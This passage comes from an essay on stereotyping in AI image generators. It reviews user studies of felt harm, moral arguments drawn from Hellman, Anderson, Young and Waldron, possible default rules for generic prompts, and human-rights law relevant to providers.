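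The researchers also measured how similar each picture was to the other 49, so a high score means that a picture is typical of the generator's output. The picture that participants most often put in the top two rows ranked only 40th of the 50 for similarity. Of the 133 participants, 39 put the third most typical picture in the bottom cell. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that what users get differs greatly from what they expect.

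The ranking task can't show whether people were dissatisfied overall, because everyone had to put a picture in the bottom cell. People also disagreed about what they expected, since even the picture most often placed in the top two rows was in the top cell for only 14 of them.

The study's 14 interviews bear more directly on dignity. Users of Stable Diffusion ranked pictures generated from prompts that matched their own gender and nationality, such as "a woman from Venezuela". Many of them felt left out. A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in either of his sets. An Indian man from a city thought mostly rural pictures made sense for India, but had still hoped for one or two pictures of people like him in a set of 50. This was a modest hope, since about a third of Indians live in cities.

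A woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh was also disappointed to see nobody like herself. Her case is weaker evidence of a fault in the generator, because Indigenous groups make up only about 1% of the country's population. As with Native Americans, even a representative set of 50 images would often include none.

The women from Mexico, Egypt and Venezuela, whose sets included the indecency filter's black squares, reacted most angrily. The Venezuelan woman's set had eight, and she was "too mad to talk" for the first few minutes of the task. Part of this anger was a response to learning from the interviewers what the squares meant and that only a few prompts produced them. The visible pictures also upset the women. The Egyptian woman was upset even though software had rated pictures of Egyptian women as less sexualised than those of American women. She may have seen something that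 the software missed, or the interviewers' explanation may have affected how she saw the other pictures.

The similarity scores support some of the complaints better than others. They fit well with a nonbinary interviewee's complaint that the figures in the nonbinary set were "women-lite", since those pictures scored 0.64–0.78 for similarity to pictures of women and only 0.38–0.46 for similarity to pictures of men.

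The Venezuelan woman and a British nonbinary person said that the faces in their sets were nearly identical. The researchers cite similarity scores of 0.62–0.79 and 0.60–0.77 as confirmation, but the set for "a person" scored 0.67–0.83, so by this measure the two sets were slightly more varied than the default. The interviewees may well have been right even so, because they were looking at faces ("They all have the same nose!") and the score measures the similarity of whole pictures.

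### South Asian focus groups

In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Google researchers Qadri, Shelby and colleagues held focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Participants suggested subjects, which the researchers turned into 120 prompts for four generators. Each participant then discussed pictures from four or five prompts.

Participants noticed much that an outsider would miss. A Pakistani participant got a dusty street with a few rickshaws for "People spending their day in Peshawar", and noted the absence of the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day", which honours the Bengali language, contained Hindi text. A Dalit academic said that pictures of Dalit daily life showed dirt and hardship but no songs or dances. When the prompt asked for a Dalit family celebrating the festival of Diwali, the celebration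 looked upper-caste, an error that an auditor checking only for a family and a festival would not have caught.

Participants connected the pictures with their own past experiences. One Indian woman said people abroad often ask her whether India is full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. A Bangladeshi participant grew up being mistaken for Indian. Another participant worried that without better portrayals "we stop imagining ourselves to be what we are". The distress therefore comes partly from decades of film and news, and the focus groups can't show how much the generators add to it.

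### Disabled people's accounts

Mack, Qadri and colleagues (2024), in *They only care to show us the wheelchair*, ran eight focus groups with 25 disabled people. The generated pictures tended to reduce each disability to a stock figure, often sad, lonely or inactive. Sometimes assistive equipment was more prominent than the person, which participants called dehumanising.

*Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) later checked whether such complaints described the generators' output more generally. It found the same default to wheelchairs as the audits of disability. Prompts for a person with a chronic illness often produced people in hospital beds with their faces covered. This order of work is sensible because the people portrayed identify the fault before software counts how often it occurs.

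Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, asked what a good picture would look like. They worked for three months with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, a Kenyan organisation for people of short stature, and an American organisation for people with dwarfism. Each organisation aimed to collect 400 suitable photographs, and its representative then rated about 300 generated pictures.

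One picture showed a woman of short stature standing on a stool at a blackboard. The Kenyan representative said that she looked like a child in uniform and could easily fall and hurt herself, because the stools people actually use have another step. Software that checked only whether the picture included a stool would have missed these problems.

Users who dislike a portrayal often can't fix it themselves. In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations* (2025), 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs wrote and edited their own prompts, but rewording largely failed to improve the pictures.

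### Viewers who expect the stereotype

People who aren't in the group portrayed can see the same pictures quite differently. In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve and colleagues (2025) first measured stereotypes with what they call the Social Stereotype Index (SSI):

$$\text{SSI}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i$$

Each $x_i$ is the answer to one question on the checklist (1 if the picture reinforces a negative stereotype, 0 if not), and $N$ is the number of questions. A picture with three yes answers out of 12 scores 0.25. The model GPT-4o answered the questions for 1,200 pictures, made by DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core from 100 prompts. It also rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes, then scored the new pictures.

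| Prompts | Questions | SSI, original prompts | SSI, rewritten prompts | GPT-4o's error rate on the new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 12 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 13% |
| Jobs | 9 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 11% |
| Traits | 10 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 7% |

The three generators had similar scores. For nationalities and jobs, the error rates in a sample that the researchers checked by hand are about as high as the scores for the rewritten prompts, so the index can't show how much stereotyping remained. What GPT-4o classes as a stereotype also shaped both the rewritten prompts and the scores. Some stereotypes clearly remained. The musician was still a Black man with a guitar, now at a public concert, and the dietitians were still all women.

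The researchers then interviewed 17 people in the United States, who described what they expected from a prompt before seeing the pictures. Later, each person compared nine pairs of picture sets, with one set in each pair from the original prompt and the other from the rewritten prompt. Their preferences were close to evenly split, despite the large drop in the index. They preferred the new pictures in 72 of 153 comparisons and the original ones in 66, and had no clear preference in 15.

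Some interviewees expected stereotyped images. One imagined a Bangladeshi person with dark skin and facial hair, based on Indian friends. Another thought that light-skinned women with Western features matched the prompt "a beautiful person", but preferred a more varied set after seeing it. People may therefore prefer the familiar images only until they see an alternative.

Nine of the interviewees were Black, six were Asian and two were white. Many of the prompts named nationalities other than their own, so their answers are mostly evidence of what outsiders accept. A developer who tuned a generator to please the average user could easily keep the stereotypes that bother the people portrayed, who are usually a small share of users.

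Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, asked 103 people to rate pictures for an imagined presentation about disability. Many wanted the people pictured to "look" disabled, and some would accept a stereotype to get that. A one-page lesson on disability stereotypes made participants less likely to use stereotyped pictures.

### Which errors people experience as harmful

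The best measurements of felt harm come from research on image search, not image generation. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied photo searches that wrongly return pictures without the object searched for. For example, a search for "oven" might return pictures of women with no oven in them, an error that fits a stereotype.

They first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects people stereotypically associate with women or men. More than half of those asked about an object saw a stereotype for only 13 of the objects, including handbags for women and ties for men. Nobody saw one for 18 others, including keyboards, although earlier researchers had treated the link between keyboards and men as a harmful stereotype.

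Participants called some recognised stereotypes harmful more often than others. Among stereotypes about women, they did so most often for the oven and least often for the hair dryer. The most common reason they gave for harm (40% of reasons) was that a stereotype implied what a group should not do. Another 26% concerned what a group is supposed to do, and only 13% concerned a negative trait. A picture can therefore seem harmful without being insulting if it suggests that someone should not take on a role.

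In two surveys, people then rated the harm they felt from different errors on a scale from 0 to 9. The table shows how much higher they rated errors that fit a stereotype than other errors.

| Survey | Compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | Neutral errors | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| 100 people | Errors that contradict a stereotype | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
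| 300 people | Neutral errors | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| 300 people | Errors that contradict a stereotype | +0.25 | −0.34 |

In a separate experiment with 600 people, Wang and colleagues found no significant effect of stereotyped search results on beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. This is consistent with the idea that stereotyped output can hurt people without persuading anyone. However, the differences in felt harm are at most about one point on a ten-point scale, and asking people directly how harmful an error is can prompt them to find some harm in it. A search engine's error with real photographs may also feel different from a picture that a generator invents.

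### Disagreement within groups

Members of the same group often notice different faults in images of it. Qadri and colleagues report that participants from an oppressed caste described the demeaning portrayal of Dalits in depth, while other Indians did not. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants objected to India standing in for all of South Asia, an objection that came up much less in the Indian groups. Participants also differed on the remedy. Some wanted generators to learn more about their cultures, while one Pakistani participant thought it might be "better to just opt out".

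The blind Kenyans who worked with Thieme and colleagues disagreed about whether to include pictures of rural life. The 16 participants at a workshop in Nairobi were all from the city, and some feared that pictures of blind people in the countryside would reinforce stereotypes. They also recognised that leaving such pictures out would silence their organisation's rural members. The organisation's representative later visited rural areas, met many blind farmers, and added farming as a theme.

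People can also disagree about whether a picture should show life as it is or as they would like it to be. The American representative of people with dwarfism wanted some pictures to include strangers staring, because this still happens and a world without it wouldn't feel true. Another person with dwarfism might find the same picture humiliating.

No single corrected image could satisfy all the people portrayed. Participants in focus groups held by Mack, Qadri and colleagues suggested showing several varied pictures for each prompt, which would at least avoid replacing one stereotype with another.

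### Samples, choice of pictures and reported offence

None of these studies can show what share of a group finds the pictures demeaning. People who volunteer to discuss how the media portray them probably care more about the subject than the rest of their group. If 10% of a group found a set of pictures upsetting and were ten times as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they would make up 53% of the volunteers.

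Volunteers differ from their group in other ways. Of the 36 South Asian participants, 17 were academic researchers, and all spoke English. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may largely reflect upper-class city dwellers.

The researchers' choice of pictures can bias the results in either direction. Qadri and colleagues used the first two pictures from each generator, so they could not pick the worst ones, but they designed the prompts to reveal cultural failures. Their participants had also spent an earlier 90-minute session discussing good and bad portrayals, so they were looking for faults. Thieme and colleagues removed clearly offensive pictures before anyone rated them, so the ratings probably make the generators look better than they are.

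A representative survey would fix the sampling problem, but reported offence would still be an imperfect measure of wrong, and can overstate it. In the larger survey by Wang and colleagues, men tended to find it worse when a search wrongly linked lipstick with a man than with a woman. A generator that minimised total offence might therefore never show a man wearing make-up. The researchers suggest that the men's reaction may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and argue that developers should give such reactions less weight.

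Reported offence can also understate the harm. Whether a picture can wrong someone who doesn't mind it is a moral question, but people may not object simply because they have seen the same portrayal all their lives. The Kenyan representative for people with vision impairments couldn't find any picture online that he thought reflected his community well. Someone who has only ever seen people with vision impairments shown as a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog has little to compare a generated picture with.

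## The moral argument: why a pattern of images could wrong anyone

An image generator might answer a hundred requests for "a leader" with a hundred pictures of men, none of them offensive in itself. Saying that this pattern wrongs women requires a moral theory, because neither a count of faces nor a complaint can show that anyone has done wrong. Philosophers have written little about generated images, so the main arguments come from work on discrimination, inequality and hate speech, and each has to be extended somewhat to cover a generator.

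### Does the pattern demean women?

Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Hellman, a law professor, was writing about segregated schools and buses. Applied to the hundred leaders, the argument is:

1. It is wrong to demean people, that is, to express that they are less worthy of concern or respect while having the power to put them down.
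2. What a practice expresses depends on its meaning in a particular culture, not on anyone's intentions or feelings.
3. Where men have long kept women out of power, drawing only men as leaders expresses that women are worth less.
4. The provider of a popular generator has the power to put women down.
5. The provider therefore wrongs women, even if the pictures change nobody's mind.

The first two premises come from Hellman. Seating teenagers at the back of a school bus insults nobody, but when Montgomery, Alabama, sent Black passengers to the back, it expressed that they were inferior. Rosa Parks refused to move and may not have felt inferior, but the city still demeaned her. Nelson Mandela's prison made Black prisoners wear short trousers, like boys, and Hellman thinks this was wrong even though Mandela kept his dignity.

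This argument doesn't depend on whether the images affect viewers or even hurt anyone's feelings, so it would be just as strong if every experiment on viewers found no effect.

The argument is most likely to fail at premise 3. A hundred images of male leaders might express only that most leaders are men or, at worst, that women are bad at leading. Hellman denies that calling someone incompetent in one area is disrespectful in the relevant sense. People can tell a friend who sings off-key to sing quietly and still care about the friend's interests as much as their own. The philosopher Stephen Darwall calls the low opinion of the friend's singing a lack of "appraisal respect" and the equal concern for the friend's interests "recognition respect". Only a failure of recognition respect demeans. Hellman also reports the objection that someone can believe men and women should have different roles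 without believing that women have less moral worth, which applies almost exactly to the images of leaders.

A defender of premise 3 could answer that leading differs from singing because leaders make decisions for everyone else, so suggesting that women don't belong among them comes close to ranking women below men. The case resembles that of segregated schools, which Hellman says sent a stronger message because education affects a child's chances in so many other areas. This reply has some force, but the hundred leaders remain a borderline case. The argument works better for the pictures of low-caste Indians, none of which showed any sign of affluence, and for the sexualised pictures of Latin American women.

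Premise 4 is also a stretch. Hellman compares a hotel that refuses a Black traveller with a homeowner who won't let a room to one. Both express contempt, but the hotel demeans the traveller because it has more power, while the homeowner may only insult them. By the same reasoning, a company with a hundred million users has far more power to demean than an illustrator who draws only male leaders. But the hotel leaves a particular traveller without a bed, and the image company does nothing comparable to any particular woman.

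Hellman sketches another way an action can demean people, even if it has no clear symbolic meaning. People can show disrespect by giving too little weight to someone's interests, as a child does by leaving a dirty kitchen for a parent who has to cook. Such ordinary thoughtlessness doesn't demean anyone, but Hellman suggests that neglect can do so when the ability to work or marry is at stake. A provider that knows about a skew, could reduce it cheaply and releases the product anyway might be guilty of demeaning neglect. The idea fits software better than symbolic insult does. It also makes the wrong depend partly on the pictures' effects, because the neglect is serious only if they put something important at risk.

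### Does it keep women in a lower standing?

Another argument starts from what equality is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes distributive equality, in which people get equal shares of some good, from relational equality, in which they relate to each other as equals rather than as superiors and inferiors. The best-known defence of the relational view, Elizabeth Anderson's *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), argues that egalitarian movements have mainly opposed the ranking of people by worth, and that unequal incomes and freedoms follow from that ranking.

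Anderson argues that to stand as equals, people must be able to vote, take part in civil society, appear in public without shame, and enter careers that are open to talent. Egalitarians should therefore oppose the glass ceiling for female executives, for example, Anderson says, even though it affects fairly privileged people.

The hundred pictures show no women, so they don't show women doing anything shameful. But a set of pictures that shows only men as leaders exalts men, and Anderson told the interviewer Yascha Mounk that society should avoid exalting people for their group identity as well as stigmatising them for it.

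In *Five Faces of Oppression* (2014), which goes back to a 1990 book, Young argues that people can sustain a hierarchy without meaning to, because oppression often works through everyday habits, media stereotypes and the assumptions of well-meaning people. The five forms Young describes are exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness, cultural imperialism and violence. As Critical Legal Thinking's *Iris Marion Young’s Five Faces of Oppression* (2023) points out, Young denies that one set of criteria can describe the oppression of every group, and a group may face several forms at once.

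Cultural imperialism is the most relevant form of oppression here. It means that a dominant group's experience and culture become the norm, while other groups are both stereotyped and overlooked. A generator presents men as the norm if it draws men for "a leader" and draws a woman only when the prompt includes the word "woman". Powerlessness is also relevant. Young writes that professionals have a "respectability" that other workers lack, because people are prepared to listen to them. Images of professionals could affect who gets that respect before they have spoken.

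The argument then runs:

1. Everyone is entitled to stand as an equal in society.
2. Stereotypes help keep some groups in a lower standing, even when nobody intends it.
3. The generator's pictures add appreciably to those stereotypes.
4. The provider could reduce this contribution at a reasonable cost.
5. By not doing so, the provider wrongs the groups concerned.

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about effects, so this argument depends on how the images affect viewers. The experiments on viewers give it only limited support, since none has shown a lasting effect. A company can have a duty to reduce a serious risk before anyone proves the harm, so the argument can hold despite some uncertainty. But it still requires a plausible estimate of the risk, and nobody has one yet.

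Anderson has a separate argument, which doesn't depend on effects, against theories of justice that would compensate people for being untalented or ugly. Anderson imagines a State Equality Board sending letters to explain the payments, and argues that the policy would insult its recipients even if the board kept its reasons secret. The argument doesn't easily extend to a generator, which doesn't apply a principle about what people deserve. It would apply to a provider that deliberately had its generator depict leaders as men because it thought women unfit to lead.

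The second argument also raises the question of which kinds of inequality count. In *Equality beyond dignity*, Albertyn and Fredman (2015) divide substantive equality in South African law into four aims: to address stigma, stereotyping, prejudice and violence; to redress social and economic disadvantage; to help people participate; and to accommodate difference by changing institutions. They associate dignity mainly with the first aim and think it is too individualistic to cover the others. The hundred leaders clearly involve stereotyping. They affect economic disadvantage only if they influence who gets jobs, and participation only if they influence who seeks power or whom others listen to.

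These aims can conflict. Albertyn and Fredman give the example of welfare schemes that reduce poverty but stigmatise the people they help. A charity's generated picture of a starving African child could similarly raise money for poor families while presenting them as helpless. Albertyn and Fredman's fourth aim is that people shouldn't have to conform to gain equality, so a generator that added women leaders only by giving them the male executive's suit, age and manner would leave part of the problem in place.

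### Does it weaken women's assurance of equal status?

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron provides the basis for a third argument in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). Waldron treats dignity as a person's social standing, and argues that people need to be able to rely on others' acceptance of it. A poster saying that a minority should leave the country damages this assurance. The damage is different from offence, because the minority's members lose some of their security as well as feeling upset. Applied to generators:

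1. Dignity requires a public assurance that others accept each person as a member of society in good standing.
2. What people see around them can strengthen or weaken that assurance.
3. Generated pictures are now part of what people see, and they show women as absent from leadership.
4. The pattern therefore weakens women's assurance of equal status, and whoever is responsible for it wrongs them.

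This argument depends on effects more than one of the other two does and less than the other. For it to hold, the pictures don't have to persuade men of anything, but they must give the people they portray or leave out less reason to rely on equal treatment.

Waldron's argument fits the hundred pictures of leaders poorly, because hardly anyone would see them together. An employer that put twenty of them on its careers page would make the pattern more public. Even then, Waldron is writing about speech that attacks a group's place in society, and pictures of men in suits are not a call for women to leave. The argument has more force for groups that are rarely portrayed decently anywhere, such as the blind Kenyans in the interview studies.

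Since the three arguments make different claims, different findings would weaken them:

| Argument | Must the pictures affect viewers? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning | No | People who know the culture don't read the pattern as a ranking of men and women |
| Lower standing | Yes | A long study finds no effect on how people treat women |
| Public assurance | Not their views of women, but women must have less reason for confidence | Few people meet the pattern in public |

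### A thesis about generated images

Goodman's (2024) undergraduate thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, *Defining and Designing an Ethical Approach to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, is one of the few ethical works specifically about generated images. Goodman argues that normalising one group in positions of power harms women and people of colour, that image generators contribute to this, and that developers must therefore protect social equality.

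Goodman's stronger argument is about responsibility. Goodman draws on the business ethicist Kirsten Martin, who holds that a company remains responsible for a task it delegates to an algorithm, and that its responsibility grows the more inscrutable and autonomous the algorithm is. Goodman also uses Abraham Singer's idea of a "justice failure", modelled on market failure. An honest business doesn't exploit gaps in the market that make everyone worse off, and by analogy it shouldn't profit from society's failure to give people equal opportunities. A developer that sells pictures built on old stereotypes arguably profits from that failure.

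The argument is weakest in linking generated pictures to harm, because much of Goodman's evidence concerns other things. One study found that companies in the bottom quarter for diversity were 25% less likely to achieve superior financial results, but it measured diversity among employees rather than in pictures, and a company's profits don't show that a stereotype wrongs anyone. Goodman also cites the 1940s studies in which about two-thirds of Black children preferred white dolls. In a small replication in 2017, most of the children chose dolls that looked like them for positive traits, though many still chose a dark-skinned doll as the mean or ugly one. The children had grown up with segregation or its aftermath, so neither the original studies nor the replication isolates the effect of representation.

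A more relevant review of research found, according to Goodman, that negative stereotypes in the media worsened the cognitive performance of people in the groups shown. But the hundred images of leaders don't openly portray women negatively, and the review doesn't cover generators. Goodman's conclusion that generators directly harm people goes further than this evidence supports.

The thesis also leaves open what a generator should draw. Goodman wants pictures that are "truly representative of contemporary society" and that help in "elevating marginalized groups", but these aims can conflict. Goodman cites figures that women are 34% of American judges but appeared in only 3% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of judges. A representative set of 100 pictures would have 34 women, while a set meant to raise women's standing might have 50 or more. A set with three women fails both aims, so Goodman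 can criticise the existing output without choosing between them, but a developer who has to set a number must choose.

### Objections and replies

In Hellman's account, the city of Montgomery expressed contempt through its rule about bus seats. The company that trains, tests and releases an image generator can likewise express contempt through the generator's pictures, even though the software itself has no beliefs or attitudes. The company needn't intend an insult, just as a parent who dances in front of a teenager's friends can humiliate the teenager without meaning to.

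This reply only partly succeeds. Everyone in Montgomery knew what the seating rule meant, whereas most users don't know that a skew exists, and those who do may see it as a technical fault. That view is harder to hold once the company knows about the skew and leaves it in place. The objection doesn't apply to the other two arguments, because a product can lower people's standing or security without expressing anything.

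A related objection is that no single image wrongs anyone. If a user asks for a leader and gets a man, neither the user nor any woman has a complaint about that one picture, so a hundred such pictures may seem harmless too. But Threet, in *Relational Egalitarianism and Emergent Social Inequalities*, describes how innocent acts can add up. When people's standards for what they admire converge, their separate expressions of esteem can create an informal status hierarchy that none of them chose.

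Image generators are an easier case than Threet's, because one company sets the default behind all hundred pictures. If an employer's hiring rule produces a hundred male managers, we can ask whether the rule is fair even if each manager is well qualified. We can ask the same about the company's default.

It is still hard to say which woman the default wrongs. Hellman rejects one explanation of segregation because it shows why the practice as a whole was wrong but not how it wronged Parks herself. In the case of the hundred leaders, nobody orders a particular woman to do anything. This is less of a problem for the second argument, which concerns the standing of a whole group.

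Sometimes the skew in the images matches the facts, and then a critic of the generator seems to be complaining about the world. But an all-male set of images is inaccurate for most leadership roles. Even if women held only 10% of leadership posts, a random sample of 100 leaders would include no women only about three times in 100,000.

Accuracy can also mean two things. Suppose that 13% of nurses are men, as in the United States, and that a developer wants each picture to match the sex of a randomly chosen real nurse as often as possible. The best policy is to draw a woman every time, which will be right 87% of the time. Drawing men 13% of the time, in proportion to reality, gives a match in only

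$$0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 77\%$$

of cases. A generator that aims for the most typical nurse in every picture will therefore produce a set with no men at all, which misrepresents nurses as a group.

When the whole set of images matches the facts, the first argument is much weaker, because the obvious meaning of the pattern is that this is how things are. The second argument is less affected, because if past exclusion produced those facts, repeating them in millions of pictures could help preserve them. But accurate pictures also have a moral use. Albertyn and Fredman say that substantive equality requires attention to actual inequalities. Pictures that showed boardrooms as half female would hide one of those inequalities.

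Users can ask for someone else, such as a woman, by adding a word to the prompt, but earlier examples showed that this sometimes fails. Even when it works and the burden seems trivial, the same people bear it each time. A male default is arguably an example of what Moreau, in *Discrimination and Subordination*, calls "structural accommodations", policies and practices that tacitly suit a privileged group's needs at the expense of others.

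Replacing an all-male default with an even random one wouldn't necessarily give more users the picture they want. Suppose that half of the users who ask for a leader want a man and half want a woman. The all-male default fails every user who wanted a woman, or 50% of the total. The random default also fails 50%, but it is fairer because the failures fall equally on both groups. If 80% of users wanted a man, the male default would fail only 20% and the random one 50%. A provider would then have a reason to keep the male default, which it would have to weigh against the moral arguments. The best solution might be to ask users what they want.

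The last common objection is that films, advertisements and stock photographs contain the same stereotypes. A wrong doesn't become acceptable because others also commit it, but critics should judge a stock library with a hundred male leaders by the same standard as a generator. Generators differ in that a few companies set the defaults for a huge number of pictures, and can change them far more quickly than thousands of directors and photographers could change their habits.

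Goodman adds that media made by people have been improving, and reports that female characters now get 55% of screen time in American youth television. A generator trained on older pictures could reverse some of that progress. Goodman also claims that no comparable correction has happened in generative AI, but this was already wrong in March 2024, and Goodman's thesis describes Google's overcorrection with Gemini.

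### What should a generic prompt produce?

If the pattern is wrong, some other pattern must be acceptable. A generator could mirror the world, give each group an equal share, aim for a target that society hasn't reached, or vary people at random. The table applies these options to three prompts, using the midpoint between the present share and an equal one as an example of a target.

| Rule | "A nurse" | "A US president" | "A medieval king" |
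|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror the world | 13% men, using US figures | No women, about 2% Black | Almost all men; ethnicity depends on the kingdom |
| Equal shares | 50% men | 50% women | Half women, which contradicts the word "king" |
| Target halfway to equality | About 32% men | 25% women | No sensible target |
| Random variety | About half men, with varied ages and ethnicities | About half women, all old enough to hold office | Men from many kingdoms |

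An advantage of mirroring is that users can check it, at least when they agree on whose world to mirror. It works tolerably for nurses, although many users would still see a stereotype. If 13% of the pictures of nurses show men, a set of four shows only women 57% of the time. That falls to about 22% with 32% men, and to about 6% with equal shares.

The prompt "a US president" is ambiguous, so mirroring could mean several things. Forty-five people have held the office, all men and one of them Black, and a history teacher might want pictures that reflect this record. Someone who wants "the" president probably means the current one, so only a picture of Donald Trump would be accurate until January 2029. A novelist may want an imaginary president, and a picture for a school poster about ambition should probably include women.

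Equal shares express a plausible idea of fairness, but they treat appearing in pictures as a good to divide, like income. Anderson argues that to stand as equals, people need access to enough of most goods, and to the same amount only of some, such as votes. Being pictured as a nurse is surely not like having a vote, so Anderson's relational view doesn't require equal shares of pictures. Equal shares also fail badly for the prompt "a medieval king", because "king" normally means a man. Rare exceptions, such as Jadwiga, who was crowned king of Poland in 1384, don't justify making half of the kings women.

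An aspirational target suits jobs whose present imbalance seems unjust. It also fits Albertyn and Fredman's view that substantive equality is asymmetric, meaning that the disadvantaged group has the stronger claim to correction. On this view, an all-male set of leaders is a more urgent problem than an all-female set of nurses. But the images of nurses matter too. Albertyn and Fredman argue that women's equality needs a radical change in who does the work at home, and pictures that present caring as women's work could make that change harder.

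A company that picks a target is deciding how society ought to look, often without telling its users, and the midpoint in the table has no special moral status. A target can also mislead viewers. If a quarter of pictured presidents were women, a child might reasonably conclude that the country had already elected a woman.

Random variety doesn't require a target for each job, and it can cover age, body shape and disability as well as sex and ethnicity. Images of a president could draw on everyone who meets the constitutional requirements, which include being at least 35. Images of a nurse would have to draw on all adults, because drawing only on working nurses would bring back the 13%.

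Random variety also works best for "a medieval king", if the generator first picks a kingdom at random and then depicts a king who fits it. The prompt doesn't mention Europe. Mansa Musa ruled Mali in the 14th century, and Ethiopia, Georgia and the Khmer Empire all had kings in the same period. A set of pictures could include several of these courts, each with the right clothes and buildings. Choosing the king's ethnicity separately from the setting would repeat the mistake Gemini made with Vikings. A white European king in every picture would be a stereotype, even if each picture were historically accurate.

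None of the four rules works for all three prompts, so a provider would do better to combine them. Choosing traits at random only where the wording and context leave them open, as suggested earlier, already handles the king's sex. The provider could add accurate proportions for requests about real people or events, and a minimum share for groups that a job's stereotype leaves out. A minimum fits Anderson's idea of having enough better than an exact quota does. Hacker and colleagues list both randomisation and a "corridor of permissible output" among their policy options, and the latter also suggests a range rather than a single correct number.

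The size of the minimum depends on how often users should see the group. If a user gets $n$ pictures, and the chance that at least one shows a member of the group should be at least $q$, then the group's share $p$ must satisfy

$$p \geq 1-(1-q)^{1/n}$$

With four pictures and $q$ = 50%, the minimum is about 16%, slightly more than the actual share of US nurses who are men. With $q$ = 80%, it is about 33%. The formula makes the choice explicit, but setting $q$ is still a moral judgement.

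Minimum shares can't help every group. Six ethnic groups with a minimum of 16% each would fill almost the whole set, and a minimum of 33% would leave room for only three. Small minorities, such as many Indigenous peoples, would still be missing from most sets of four unless the provider raised their share by lowering another group's. For these minorities, it may matter more that the generator draws them well when a user asks for them.

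Changing the distribution of pictures also has limits. Young argues that redistributing goods won't end exploitation while the institutions that produce it stay the same. Similarly, a company could show women in half of its pictures of leaders and still promote only men.

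## The legal argument: stereotyped images as an indirect violation of rights

Something can be morally wrong without breaking the law. A legal claim requires a duty, someone who owes it, and usually a person or group whose position has worsened in a way the law recognises. Critics who call stereotyped output an indirect violation of rights use "indirect" in at least three senses, and evidence for a claim in one sense may not support a claim in another.

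### Three meanings of "indirect"

In discrimination law, the word describes a neutral-looking practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. An employer discriminates indirectly, for example, by demanding flawless German for a job that doesn't need it. Applied to a generator, the claim is:

1. The provider gives every user the same default pictures for "a CEO", whatever the user's sex or ethnicity.
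2. That default puts women, or people who aren't white, at a particular disadvantage.
3. The disadvantage arises in a field the law covers, such as employment or services offered to the public.
4. The provider has no legitimate aim that makes the default appropriate and necessary.

"Indirect" can also mean that the harm passes through other people's minds:

1. The generator shows white men as CEOs far more often than a defensible baseline would.
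2. People who see the pictures come to think of women as less suited to lead.
3. Some of those people then treat women worse, for instance by promoting a man instead.
4. That treatment violates women's right to equality.
5. The provider, or a state that failed to regulate it, shares the responsibility.

Audits can prove the first step of this argument. The second and third are much less certain, because the experiments on viewers found only brief shifts, mostly in judgements about the jobs shown.

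Human rights lawyers also use "indirect" for a company's part in harm that someone else does:

1. A customer, such as a charity or an employer, uses generated pictures in a way that harms people's rights.
2. The generator helped to bring about that harm.
3. The provider could have foreseen the harm and reduced the risk at a reasonable cost.
4. The provider didn't do so.

If a charity publishes a degrading picture of disabled people, the publication may itself be the harm, so this last argument doesn't require anyone's attitudes to change.

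### What treaties require of states

Human rights treaties mostly protect people against the states that sign them. Almost every state has joined the main treaties on discrimination. In 2024, Hacker and colleagues counted 182 parties to the convention on racial discrimination (ICERD) and 189 to the convention on discrimination against women (CEDAW).

Article 1 of CEDAW defines discrimination as a distinction, exclusion or restriction based on sex that has the "effect or purpose" of impairing women's enjoyment of their rights. Discrimination under this definition therefore does not require intent. But a critic of the CEO pictures would still have to name a right that women enjoy less because of them.

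Article 5 supports the critics' argument better. It requires states to take all appropriate measures to change social and cultural patterns of conduct, in order to eliminate prejudices and practices based on the idea that either sex is inferior or on "stereotyped roles for men and women". A state therefore has a duty to act against the stereotype itself, even before anyone loses a job because of it. Article 7 of ICERD requires states to combat racial prejudice through education, culture and information. Article 8 of the disability convention requires them to combat stereotypes and to encourage the media to portray disabled people in keeping with the treaty. Such a policy could obviously cover a generator that draws nearly every disabled person in a wheelchair.

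These articles leave states a lot of choice about how to act. "All appropriate measures" could mean regulating generators, funding better datasets or teaching children about stereotypes. The best known findings under Article 5 concern a state's own officials. In *Vertido v. Philippines* (2010), the committee that monitors CEDAW found a violation because a judge had relied on myths about how rape victims behave. But Article 2 of CEDAW extends the state's duty to discrimination by any "person, organization or enterprise", so someone could conceivably bring a complaint against a state for failing to regulate a private generator.

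The United States, where many leading providers are based, has signed CEDAW and the disability convention but never ratified either. It therefore has no binding duty under the two treaties with the most useful wording on sex and disability, though it is a party to ICERD.

### What companies are responsible for

Companies can't breach a treaty they haven't joined, so the standard for them is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, even where national law requires less. No court enforces the principles directly, although states can turn parts of them into law.

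Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026) explains that Principle 13 distinguishes between causing harm, contributing to it, and being directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop, while one that is only linked to the harm should use its influence over whoever is responsible.

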